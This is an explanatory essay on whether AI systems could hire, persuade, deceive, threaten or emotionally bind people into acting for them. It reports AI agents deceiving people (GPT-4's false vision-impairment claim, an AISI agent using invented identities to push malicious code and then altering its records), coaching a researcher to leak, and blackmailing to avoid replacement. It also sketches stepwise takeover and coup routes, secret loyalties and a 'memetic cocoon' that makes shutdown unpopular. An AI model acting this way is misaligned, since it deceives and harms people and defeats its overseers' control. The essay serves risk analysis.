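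People do complete real jobs for AI agents. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* relays the case of an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to bring more. The errand was small, but the agent apparently both identified the need and arranged for someone to meet it.

The low completion rate reflects a shortage of serious clients, so it is less reassuring than it may seem. Mehta and Deshkumar give two totals for applications, 29,953 and 50,953, and even the smaller one is about 100 for every place filled. More than half of the tasks in YeckehZaare's sample were marked "cancelled", and the two rival marketplaces he checked were nearly empty. An agent with a real job to fill and the money to pay for it would probably find somebody to take it. It might not even need the money. One of the two researchers applied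 for a job following an Instagram page, did it, sent in the screenshot as proof and never heard back, so the client got the follow without paying.

Finding somebody in a particular town is harder. Over 90% of the postings in February allowed remote work, so the large number of applications shows little about how many people would travel across a given city at short notice.

### AI agents as employers

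Most of what a dangerous AI would need from people takes much longer than an errand, which lasts about an hour. The best evidence on longer employment comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses. In an earlier trial with Anthropic, a Claude model ran a small office shop and used an email tool to ask Andon Labs' staff to restock the fridge. In 2026, Andon Labs also let agents hire people.

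Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in April under Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a budget of up to $100,000. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, logo and interior design, advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants and hired staff, while people signed the lease and helped with the permits. Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay. Luna did not tell applicants at the start of their interviews that their only boss would be an AI. But when one applicant, Felix Johnson, asked whether he would speak to a human during the hiring process, Luna said he would not, whereas GPT-4 had told the TaskRabbit worker that it was not a robot.

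Luna was better at hiring people than at managing them. It failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find an employee at the last minute. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while the agent was offline, but the employee on duty was not authorised to take their money. The mugs arrived broken after about two weeks of emails, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

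In August, Luna fired a worker who had repeatedly come in late and left the shop closed for hours. Luna took months to act because the staff handbook it had written was no longer in its memory, and it did so only after people at Andon Labs reminded it of the rules. Barmann (2026) adds in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the same employee had once bought snacks on the company card after Luna withdrew its approval. Luna recommended replacing the worker with somebody who had missed their first interview. Another employee told Pirate Wires that his boss was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

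Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini, had similar trouble. Mona advertised for a barista, read the applications, held phone interviews and made the offers without human help, according to Fortune (2026). Staff took orders from it over Slack, a workplace messaging service. But by the time the café had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, it had made only $5,700 in sales, Futurism reports. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode.

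RentAHuman has tried something similar with an AI-managed laundromat. Its launch post on Y Combinator's site describes the project as a way to learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures, but gives no results.

These trials probably make AI employers look better in some ways, and worse in others, than a dangerous one would be. Andon Labs provided the lease, the payroll and a legal employer, and its staff stepped in when the agent got stuck. But the experiment guaranteed workers' pay, so they had little reason to fear the boss, and Andon Labs did not rush to prevent mistakes it had set out to study. Within a year, a newer model or a better memory system might also fix faults such as forgetting a handbook.

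### What payment can buy now

An AI agent with a payment card can now find people to take photographs, make phone calls, deliver things or open online accounts, often for $25 or less and without explaining why. People also apply for jobs that ought to make them suspicious. A posting for Gmail accounts drew 87 applications, a request for help with security codes drew 79, and a posting connected with impersonating a job candidate drew 72. These applications don't show that any fraud was completed, and some applicants might have backed out on learning more, but a shortage of willing workers does not seem to be what limits these clients.

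An agent also does not need a specialised marketplace. GPT-4's tasker came from TaskRabbit and Luna's staff came from Indeed, both built for human clients. Closing RentAHuman would make hiring less convenient for software, and stricter identity checks might hinder it more, but an agent that can write a normal advertisement and hold a normal conversation could hire through other sites.

The jobs on record are mostly errands, online chores and shop work, and the evidence doesn't extend to anything like a secret building project or a laboratory. At the median price, a thousand errands would cost $25,000, more than the budget of the Stockholm café. Managing the workers would be harder than paying them, because the agent would have to instruct a thousand strangers, check their proof and replace those who failed to turn up, when Luna could barely keep one small shop open.

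A plan would be harder to carry out if the AI hid its purpose from the workers. Mona's baristas could stop her from cooking the eggs because they knew she was trying to run a café. Workers who know only their own task cannot point out that it will ruin the plan, so the AI has to get the details right by itself.

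## Can an AI persuade, deceive or threaten people into acting for it?

Some help is much harder to buy from a stranger than an errand. A programmer who maintains widely used software is unlikely to approve suspicious code for $25, and an employee who could lose her career over a leak will want a better reason than a fee. To get such people to act, an AI would have to persuade them, lie to them, threaten them, or use affection they already feel for it.

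The evidence on persuasion, deception and threats includes tests of both ability and tendency. Some experiments instruct a model to influence people and measure how well it does. Others give the model a different task and observe whether it tries to influence anyone without being asked. A model could have the ability without the tendency, or the reverse, but an AI that recruited people for its own ends would need both.

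### Persuasion

The best evidence on AI's ability to persuade comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which AI systems and human persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

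The researchers tried to make the human side as strong as possible. Besides ordinary people recruited online, it included roughly the top tenth of 1,154 contestants in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, and 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best performers could win £1,000.

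| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row uses only the AI conversations from the coached debaters' own experiment, so its lead is not strictly comparable with the others.)

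For coaching, the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers slowed it to the debaters' pace, limiting it to messages of about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed, and the number of claims predicted very closely how persuasive each group was.

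The AI therefore seems to win by producing more arguments, which may not help much with recruitment. Facts about rail fares may well change someone's view of rail policy, but a person who hesitates to break the law doesn't usually lack facts. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations did more to change people's opinions than to get them to take political action.

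The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Most of the difference came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers. That share is more relevant to recruitment than the average gift, because a person either agrees to help or doesn't.

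Giving away part of a pound is also very different from committing a risky or criminal act. The participants had only just received the money, the charity was famous and respectable, and nobody could get into trouble. If an AI asked someone to copy a confidential file, that person would risk dismissal or prison, would probably know it was wrong, and would have more than a few minutes to think it over. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation low-stakes and say the results may differ where more is at risk.

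The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A plan that takes half a year would need helpers who stay convinced that long. An AI could keep talking to them, but it is not yet known whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

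But averages may understate the danger, because a plot, unlike a political campaign, needs to persuade only a few people to do something extreme. If an AI asked a million people to do something seriously wrong and one in 100,000 agreed, it would have ten helpers. An experiment with 7,000 participants would almost certainly miss so rare a response. However, the AI would first have to reach a million people, and the 999,990 who refused could report it.

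Hackenburg and colleagues told every model to persuade, so their results don't show whether models try to persuade people without being told to. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest case of that tendency, a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 works as an office assistant called Atlas for a fictional team at Anthropic. In the story, the company is about to announce that a new model can withstand a certain attack, and Atlas finds older results in which the model failed against an attack a tenth as long.

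Atlas first raised the problem with the person responsible, then with the team lead, then with the company's leadership, as a conscientious employee might. The leadership said they were confident in the result, and Atlas accepted this. After the launch, the person responsible resigned and the folder of older results disappeared. Atlas then tried to email an outside audit team, but the system blocked the message. Atlas could also read a channel shared with other AI companies but could not post in it.

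In reasoning that its colleagues could not see, Atlas then considered which humans might help it and chose Jenny, a junior researcher it described as scared but possibly willing to act. It sent her a link to the evidence and listed ways a human could get the information out. It told her more than once that she did not have to do anything and warned her about the risk to her job, but it also kept sending her updates that made the matter seem urgent, and thanked her for believing it. When Jenny asked for help with a post that wouldn't look like whistleblowing, Atlas drafted an innocent-sounding question about methods, and she posted it in the channel that Atlas could not use.

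This is very close to a small-scale version of the dependence argument, since the AI lacked an access right and persuaded a person who had it. The researchers had forbidden the simulated colleagues to suggest going outside the company, so the idea of using Jenny came from the model. Jenny knew the purpose and shared it, which makes her a persuaded instrument. The purpose was decent, but the same sequence of messages would work just as well for an AI that was mistaken about the facts or had a worse cause.

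The simulation is not evidence that a model can persuade a real person, because another AI model played Jenny. A real junior researcher might have shown the messages to her manager. Lynch and colleagues were also looking for bad behaviour, so they wrote a scenario in which every proper route fails and instructed Atlas to do the right thing even when it was hard. They could not measure how often models coach people in this way, because each step looks reasonable on its own. They did count how often a model itself leaked the information, which happened in 9 of 260 runs across 13 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also coached people in some runs, but Opus 4.7 usually behaved better.

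### Deception

Deception requires less of its target than persuasion does, because a person who misunderstands a task doesn't have to agree with its real purpose. For instance, a TaskRabbit worker who had begun to wonder about a small job from GPT-4 completed it after GPT-4 falsely claimed to have a vision impairment.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found some evidence that people are bad at noticing untruths in a text conversation. They checked the persuaders' factual claims and asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims also persuaded people about as much as true ones. The participants were mostly strangers discussing public policy for pay, with no particular reason to check anything, and a person about to take a real risk would presumably look harder.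 An AI that states something false is also not necessarily trying to deceive.

The most serious known case of AI agents deceiving people without instructions to do so happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had given agents a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network and run it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

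In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers, a real person, to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused. Agents also messaged other people to try to get them to run harmful code, and one suspicious recipient opened it in an isolated environment built for the purpose. AISI noticed odd network traffic on the morning of 28 July and shut everything down within about an hour. It has found no evidence of harm outside the test.

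If the maintainer had said yes, he or she would have been an unwitting instrument, believing that several users wanted a useful change when an AI had invented those users. The AI had picked a real person who held a permission it lacked, just as Atlas did with Jenny, who was not real.

The test conditions were unusual in ways that made the behaviour more likely:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity.
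- In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope.
- Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but nobody had told them not to. AISI had not thought such an instruction clearly necessary for models that had been through safety training.

The mistaken instructions only partly explain this behavior, because some agents did the same even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

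AISI also cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed everything was part of a fictional exercise. It describes the evidence so far as mixed. The answer matters a good deal for judging the model's character, because an agent that lies to someone it believes is fictional is less alarming than one that lies to someone it believes is real. It matters much less to the maintainer, who faced the same false identities either way. An agent that cannot tell a test from the real world is also dangerous in its own right if its behaviour depends on which one it thinks it is in.

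The incident is stronger evidence of a tendency to deceive than any simulation, because the targets were real and nobody had asked for the deception. Judging by the figures, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, or about one in five. That rate should not be applied to ordinary use, because the task was hard, the filters were off, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

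The incident is weaker evidence of ability, because the attempt on the maintainer failed, as did the other serious attempts. But maintainers are harder targets than most people, because their job includes reviewing strangers' code with suspicion. AISI says that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that stopping them depended on somebody being alert, with no technical barrier as a backup.

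### Threats

A threat can work on someone who hasn't been persuaded or deceived. The best-known evidence that an AI might use one comes from experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, which include the example of the user's affair mentioned earlier. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the set-up from the document that accompanied Claude 4. The researchers gave the model access to invented emails showing that a new system was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

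Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, which the researchers considered extreme, a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

These percentages describe the models' behavior in one carefully constructed situation, not their behavior in general. The emails contained little besides news that the model would be replaced and proof that the engineer responsible was having an affair, which gave the model both a motive and a means for blackmail. Few real inboxes would put the two together. A model trained on many novels might reasonably infer that the scenario was fictional and that it was meant to use the affair.

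Later research by Anthropic largely supports this reading. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the behavior to Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and included nothing about using tools on its own. In an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would, a pattern it probably learned from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

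Their explanation makes the result less sinister, but the behavior could still be harmful. A real conflict between an AI agent and the people about to shut it down would also look like the start of a dramatic story, and a model that plays the villain in that situation would do as much damage as one that intends harm.

The explanation also suggested ways to reduce the misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in situations very like the tests. This lowered the average rate of misconduct across three tests, including the one for blackmail, only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas worked equally well. In a separate experiment, training on documents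 about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completed the original test without blackmailing anyone. The 96% figure therefore no longer applies to Claude, but these results don't cover other companies' models.

A model may get a perfect score on a famous test partly because it recognises the test. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers suppressed the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to awareness of being evaluated, and its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%. That figure may overstate the problem in later models, because Sonnet 4.5 is one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on close imitations of the test, and Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar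 situations far more often than its successors. The 7% is also far below 96%, so awareness of being tested does not explain most of the improvement.

All of this evidence concerns what AI systems tend to do. The blackmail experiments don't show whether a threat would work, because the engineer was fictional and no real person had to decide whether to give in. The threat was also an easy kind, since it was meant to stop someone from doing something, which takes only one frightened decision. An AI that wanted work out of a person would have to keep them afraid for as long as the work lasted and check that they were doing it properly. A person under threat also has a strong reason to look for a way out.

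To threaten people, an AI would also need leverage over them. It might find a secret in someone's email, as in the test, or use what a tasker has already done for it. Models can find such material when a user asks. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help its user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. In that case a person was using the AI, but an AI seeking leverage for itself would search the files in the same way.

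The closest recorded case to a threat outside the laboratory is milder. An AI agent known as MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind. This was pressure more than blackmail, because the attack came after the refusal and didn't rely on a secret. The case shows that an agent in real use, outside a scripted test, can respond to a refusal by attacking the person who refused.

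### Attachment

Some people who talk to a chatbot every day come to love it, and they may do things for it, or because of it, that no stranger could persuade them to do. Hackenburg and colleagues used only strangers, and they note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. Whether companion chatbots have the same advantage with their users is much harder to test, because no ethics committee would approve an experiment that led people to fall in love with a chatbot and then asked them to commit a crime.

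The best-documented case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, the man who set out to kill the Queen with a crossbow. He was 19 when police arrested him at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, and had by then exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, his companion on Replika, as BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports. The judge who sentenced him in October 2023, Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, set out the order of events in detail, and the order matters:

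1. Early in 2021, Chail formed a plan to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919. That spring he applied for police and military jobs, partly to get close to the royal family.
2. On 9 November he bought the crossbow.
3. On 2 December he joined Replika, and three days later he told Sarai that he was an assassin.
4. On 11 December Sarai told him that his purpose was to live. On 17 December he told it that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it approved.
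5. On 22 December he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.
6. On 24 December he said that he would die the next day. Sarai replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that death would unite them.

When Chail first opened the app, his plan was about ten months old and the weapon was already in the house. Hilliard found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became mentally ill and before he used the chatbot. By Christmas, however, Chail had become psychotic and believed he was in touch with an angel. The Dial's *The AI Accomplice* reports that one of his psychiatrists told the court Chail saw the chatbot as a conduit to a spiritual entity.

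How much the chatbot contributed is less certain than some accounts suggest. Krook writes that the judge found its encouragement to be part of the reason for the crime, but the sentencing remarks contain no such finding. Their statements about encouragement come from the psychiatrists. Dr Brown thought that Chail's loneliness and depression would have made him particularly vulnerable to it. Professor Blackwood, who disagreed with Brown about nearly everything else, thought that the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced Chail's intentions. In his own conclusions, the judge gave weight to Chail's belief that he would be with Sarai after death, a hope Chail had described to Brown as quite a big motive.

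The app helped create the attachment. On 9 December, Sarai brought up role play and suggested a romantic one. When Chail asked nine days later whether it loved him only because of its programming, it said it was a robot through and through, but the next day it told him their love was real. Companion apps are built to produce this kind of bond, so Sarai's tendency to seek one was a feature of the product, not a sign that the system had any further aim.

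In this case, encouragement is quite easy to distinguish from direction. A person encourages a crime by approving of a plan that somebody else has made, and directs one by supplying the aim or the steps. Sarai came closest to directing Chail when it reassured him about acting early and, according to his journal, told him that his target would be at a castle.

Sarai's messages were also inconsistent. Within a single week, it told him both that his purpose was to live and that his plan to kill was wise. Neither a system aiming to have the Queen killed nor one aiming to protect him would have sent both messages. They look like the output of a program that went along with whatever its user seemed to need at the time.

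The first of these replies may have ended the attack. Chail told the police two months later that he gave up because, while hiding in the grounds, he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live. This account helped his defence, but the judge accepted it. If it is true, a single sentence the chatbot had written two weeks earlier led him to abandon a plan he had been preparing for most of a year. The case is then better evidence that attachment gives a chatbot power over a user than that the chatbot aimed to use that power for harm.

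A user's devotion could help an AI that did want to use it, because a devoted user may keep secrets from everybody but the machine, as a secret plan requires. Chail, for example, hid his preparations from his family and wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai. But a person in his state of mind would be a poor choice for work that needed judgement or patience, and Chail announced his intentions to the first officer who asked if he could help.

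One case from 2021 cannot show how often users who are attached to a chatbot act on what it tells them, or how today's models would respond to a user like Chail. His chatbot, Sarai, was primitive by 2026 standards. People also have far more conversations with chatbots now. Hackenburg and colleagues put the users of general-purpose chatbots at hundreds of millions a week. If careless replies pushed one in a million of them towards something terrible, that would be hundreds of people. But they would not be working together or towards a goal the AI had set. To turn them into its instruments, an AI would have to identify which users were willing, give each a task that served its plan, and keep its story consistent from day to day, which Sarai failed to do over two weeks.

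## How could AI-directed people bring about a catastrophe?

A catastrophe here means an event that kills a large part of humanity or takes away people's power to govern themselves. Running errands for an AI agent is far from that, and the main routes from one to the other differ in who is in charge. A misaligned AI could recruit people to carry out parts of an attack. A human leader could use an AI to organise his accomplices. An AI could ally itself with a ruler or a mass movement. Or institutions could get used to carrying out AI decisions, with nobody in charge. None of this has happened, so the case for each route rests on historical comparisons, small experiments and arguments about incentives.

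### A misaligned AI recruits people for parts of an attack

Bengio and colleagues think nobody can predict exactly how a superintelligent AI would act against people, just as nobody can predict the moves of a chess program that is certain to beat them. They still sketch three broad stages. The AI makes careful plans and acquires resources and skills, then gains influence through manipulation, bribery and hacking, and finally disempowers humanity, perhaps with an engineered pathogen. Without capable robots, it would need people for much of this. An attack might go as follows:

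1. The AI obtains money and finds somewhere to run out of its developer's sight.
2. It divides the attack into jobs that look ordinary on their own, such as renting a building, receiving deliveries or doing a piece of technical work.
3. It finds somebody for each job and gives each person a different reason for it.
4. It checks the results, replaces people who quit or make mistakes, and changes the plan when something goes wrong.
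5. Somebody carries out the last job, which may be as simple as delivering a parcel.

Most of these people would be doing paid work without knowing its purpose. A few jobs would need expertise, and an expert is more likely to recognise what the work is for. The AI would have to give the expert a convincing cover story, or find one who was willing to help or vulnerable to threats.

The AI would need to know how to design the attack. It would also need to manage workers it could see only through photographs and messages. Krook compares such an agent to the mastermind in a heist film, who is sometimes the only character who knows the whole plan. He notes that the original plan in these films almost always fails, so the mastermind has to make a new one. An AI would also have to improvise, with workers who did not know the plan.

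The evidence is therefore weakest for the fourth step. AI agents have hired people for errands and shop work, but no agent in the recorded cases has combined the skilled work of several people who did not know what they were making. It is easy to divide a purchase among strangers but much harder to divide difficult technical work, because much of the skill lies in noticing that a result looks odd and working out why.

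A plan with many essential jobs is likely to fail if each job depends on one person, but an AI could improve the odds by hiring two people for each. Suppose there are 20 jobs, each with a 90% chance of success. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the AI hires 20 more people, so that each job has two, and only one of them needs to succeed, each job's chance rises to 99% and the whole plan's to about 82%.

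This reply works only if the two workers fail independently. A mistake in the AI's instructions would mislead both in the same way. Forty people also have more opportunities than twenty to notice something strange.

If a biological attack succeeded, Bengio and colleagues expect that a vaccine would take months or years even with friendly AIs working on it, mostly because of clinical trials and manufacturing. The attacker could release other pathogens in the meantime. But an AI that still needed people to keep it running would have reason to prefer a limited attack, or merely the threat of one. An AI that didn't care about surviving, or that expected people to shut it down anyway, would not have that reason to hold back.

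### A human leader has an AI organise the accomplices

An AI could do the same kind of organising for a person who wanted power. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a small group or even one person could use AI to take over a country. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. They assume AI systems that are much more capable than those of 2025 and outperform the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking.

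Even dictators currently need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders. Forethought's examples include the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when two senior American officials left their posts rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. AI systems loyal to one person would remove this check by taking over the officials' work.

Forethought is therefore mostly concerned with AI that replaces accomplices. Until AI can do that, a plotter still needs people, but AI can reduce how many of them have to agree. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, an army relies on AI for strategic advice, and most of its personnel use the same system. A few senior officers with exclusive access to the most advanced hacking tools decide that the civilian government is endangering the country. They use the tools to make the advice system tell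 everybody at once that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. The officers then occupy the main government buildings without serious opposition from the rest of the army.

The false message works because each soldier's decision depends on what he expects the others to do. A captain might resist if he thought most of the army would join him, but not if he expected to stand alone. The coup therefore succeeds if enough captains believe it already has. Plotters have long tried to create this impression by seizing radio stations. The AI adviser would be more effective because soldiers already trust it and it could answer each captain's doubts individually.

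In a coup, only the senior officers know the plan. The soldiers who guard the buildings are subordinate instruments, and those who stay in barracks help by doing nothing. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions that could stop other forces from intervening. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, so the basic method needs no new technology.

The plotters could also come from an AI company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own unreleased systems, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model. Without proper oversight, they could start using it to gather power for themselves before anyone outside the company knew what it could do.

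Such a chief executive might use what Forethought calls a secret loyalty, in which an AI appears to serve one institution while working for somebody else. He could order the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and that generation would do the same to its successors. If an army eventually bought one of these systems, officers who followed its advice would be serving the executive without knowing it.

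Researchers have already trained models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. But in 2025 Forethought described this deception as basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. A secret loyalty also has to be flexible to be useful, and it is much easier to make a model that misbehaves when it sees a particular phrase than one that pursues its hidden master's interests in any situation.

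The officers in the army scenario don't need a secret loyalty, because they hack the system. The least certain part of their plan is whether soldiers would act on the message without checking it. Soldiers could check it by telephone, through friends in other units or on television, but they have to believe it for only a few hours. The effect of AI persuasion on political opinions fades over months, which would matter little here because the officers are trying to take a capital by nightfall.

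The main objection to this model is that coups are very rare in stable democracies, and that plotters already have capable human staff to plan them. Forethought accepts the first point. But if coups are rare there largely because a plotter needs so many people to cooperate, their past rarity is weak evidence that they will stay rare once AI reduces the number needed. Forethought considers the danger much greater if one AI project is far ahead of all the others, but still serious if several companies have similar systems.

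### One coup, two possible rulers

A person's AI-assisted coup may look exactly like one that an AI carries out through a person. Suppose a defence minister uses an AI planner to overthrow her own government. The planner identifies the key commanders and what would win over each of them, drafts the orders, and arranges for the army's advice system to announce that resistance is pointless. Troops then seize the parliament. This is a human takeover if the planner is loyal to the minister, but the beginning of an AI takeover if the planner is misaligned and helped her because a grateful ruler would be useful to it.

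A witness would see the same events in both cases, because the minister and the planner have the same goal that day. The orders carry her signature, and the soldiers believe they are obeying her. Even the minister could not tell the two cases apart, since she judges the planner by whether its advice works.

The two stories diverge when her goals differ from the planner's. Six months later, she decides to replace the planner with a rival company's system. A loyal planner hands over its files, but a misaligned one might delay, warn her that the officials recommending the change are plotting against her, or stop passing on her orders. If she has by then put AI systems in place of the officers who helped her, nobody is left to enforce her decision.

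Forethought similarly expects that a leader could stage a coup with AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, and that it might succeed for a time, until the systems took power for themselves. Forethought also says that secret loyalty closely resembles what researchers call scheming, in which an AI hides its own aims during training. In both cases the system conceals what it is working for, but a person deliberately creates a secret loyalty, while scheming emerges without anyone intending it.

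People disagree about whether rule by a person or by an AI would be worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who see a trade-off between the two risks, warn that if several people had access to an obedient AI, any of them could try to subjugate the rest. A LessWrong post introducing the coup study, *AI-enabled coups*, suggests that one person's rule over the world might be worse than an AI's. It adds that coups would deserve more attention even if they were only a tenth as bad, because so few people work on them. Forethought warns that loyal AI systems could keep pursuing a human ruler's goals long after the ruler's death.

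*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) raises the possibility that a misaligned AI could one day use remote coordination to orchestrate something similar to Chile's 1973 coup. On 11 September that year, the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende, although his coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36% to 44% only six months earlier. The coup shows that an elected government can lose power in a day if its army turns against it. It is much weaker evidence that an outsider could turn the army, because Chile's officers had rank, weapons and political aims of their own.

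### An AI finds a patron or a following

An AI that could not take power itself might ally with someone who already had it, such as the dictator in Bengio and colleagues' example. The AI would probably begin by giving good advice. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI could build trust before trying to manipulate anyone, and then only nudge a person who was already hesitating between two options. A nudge would reveal less of the AI's plan than an open proposal.

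Once the ruler relied on the AI, the exchange could grow. The AI might offer better surveillance, new weapons or a way to outmanoeuvre a rival. In return it would need things the ruler might well want anyway, such as more data centres, more robots and fewer restrictions on AI. Officials would order the construction and workers would do it, all as subordinate instruments of a plan they believed was the ruler's. The AI would have to persuade only the ruler, who would not need to know that it had a plan of its own.

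The danger comes when an alliance between a ruler and an AI ends. Bengio and colleagues compare the alliance to peace between two nuclear powers, which is stable as long as each can destroy the other. A ruler can deter the AI in a similar way while he can cut off its electricity, but not once it has robots and a power supply that he cannot switch off.

A dictator might hand control of his country to an AI system even if he is unusually good at spotting threats to his power. He fears popular generals because they have troops and a following, and an AI adviser would appear to have neither. He may also worry more about what a rival country could do with AI than about the system in his own palace. Bengio and colleagues think autocracies are more likely than other governments to take unwarranted risks of this kind because they lack certain checks and balances.

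The AI would need great patience, the ability to judge one person very well, and something valuable to offer. It would also have to hide its aims for years from a suspicious ruler and from the rivals of everyone it helped. There is little evidence that an AI could do this. Experiments on AI persuasion have used short conversations with strangers about policy or small donations, and a ruler would have far more at stake than those participants did.

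The alternative to one powerful patron is a very large number of ordinary supporters. *AI Deception* (2023) distinguishes soft power over people, which works through appeal and prestige, from hard power, which works through violence and threats. Its examples of soft power include companion chatbots, media campaigns and religions led by AI. (AI systems had already given sermons by then.)

The most developed version of this idea is the "memetic cocoon", a layer of human support that protects an AI until it can protect itself. It assumes an AI that is very good at changing beliefs but can run only in a few large data centres, where people could switch it off. Seizing infrastructure would be too dangerous for such an AI. Winning over a few managers at its developer would be dangerous too, because a single refusal could split the company and alarm the government. The AI therefore tries to make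 its own shutdown unpopular with as many people as possible:

1. It produces funny or moving material that attracts devoted fans. The company allows this because it keeps customers engaged.
2. The fans become a movement. Some members treat its message as a faith and others as a metaphor for a prosperous partnership with AI, while a few conclude that the AI is going to win and that they had better be on its side.
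3. The movement starts businesses and offers its members work and friendship. Outsiders come to depend on its products, and politicians want its votes.
4. Shutting the AI down would now harm millions of people, so governments hesitate.
5. Members build the factories and robots that will eventually let the AI do without them.

For most of this time the followers act openly and legally. They buy things, vote and protest, and many may believe they are defending their own interests. The AI would need to appeal to very different audiences at once and keep a strategy going for years.

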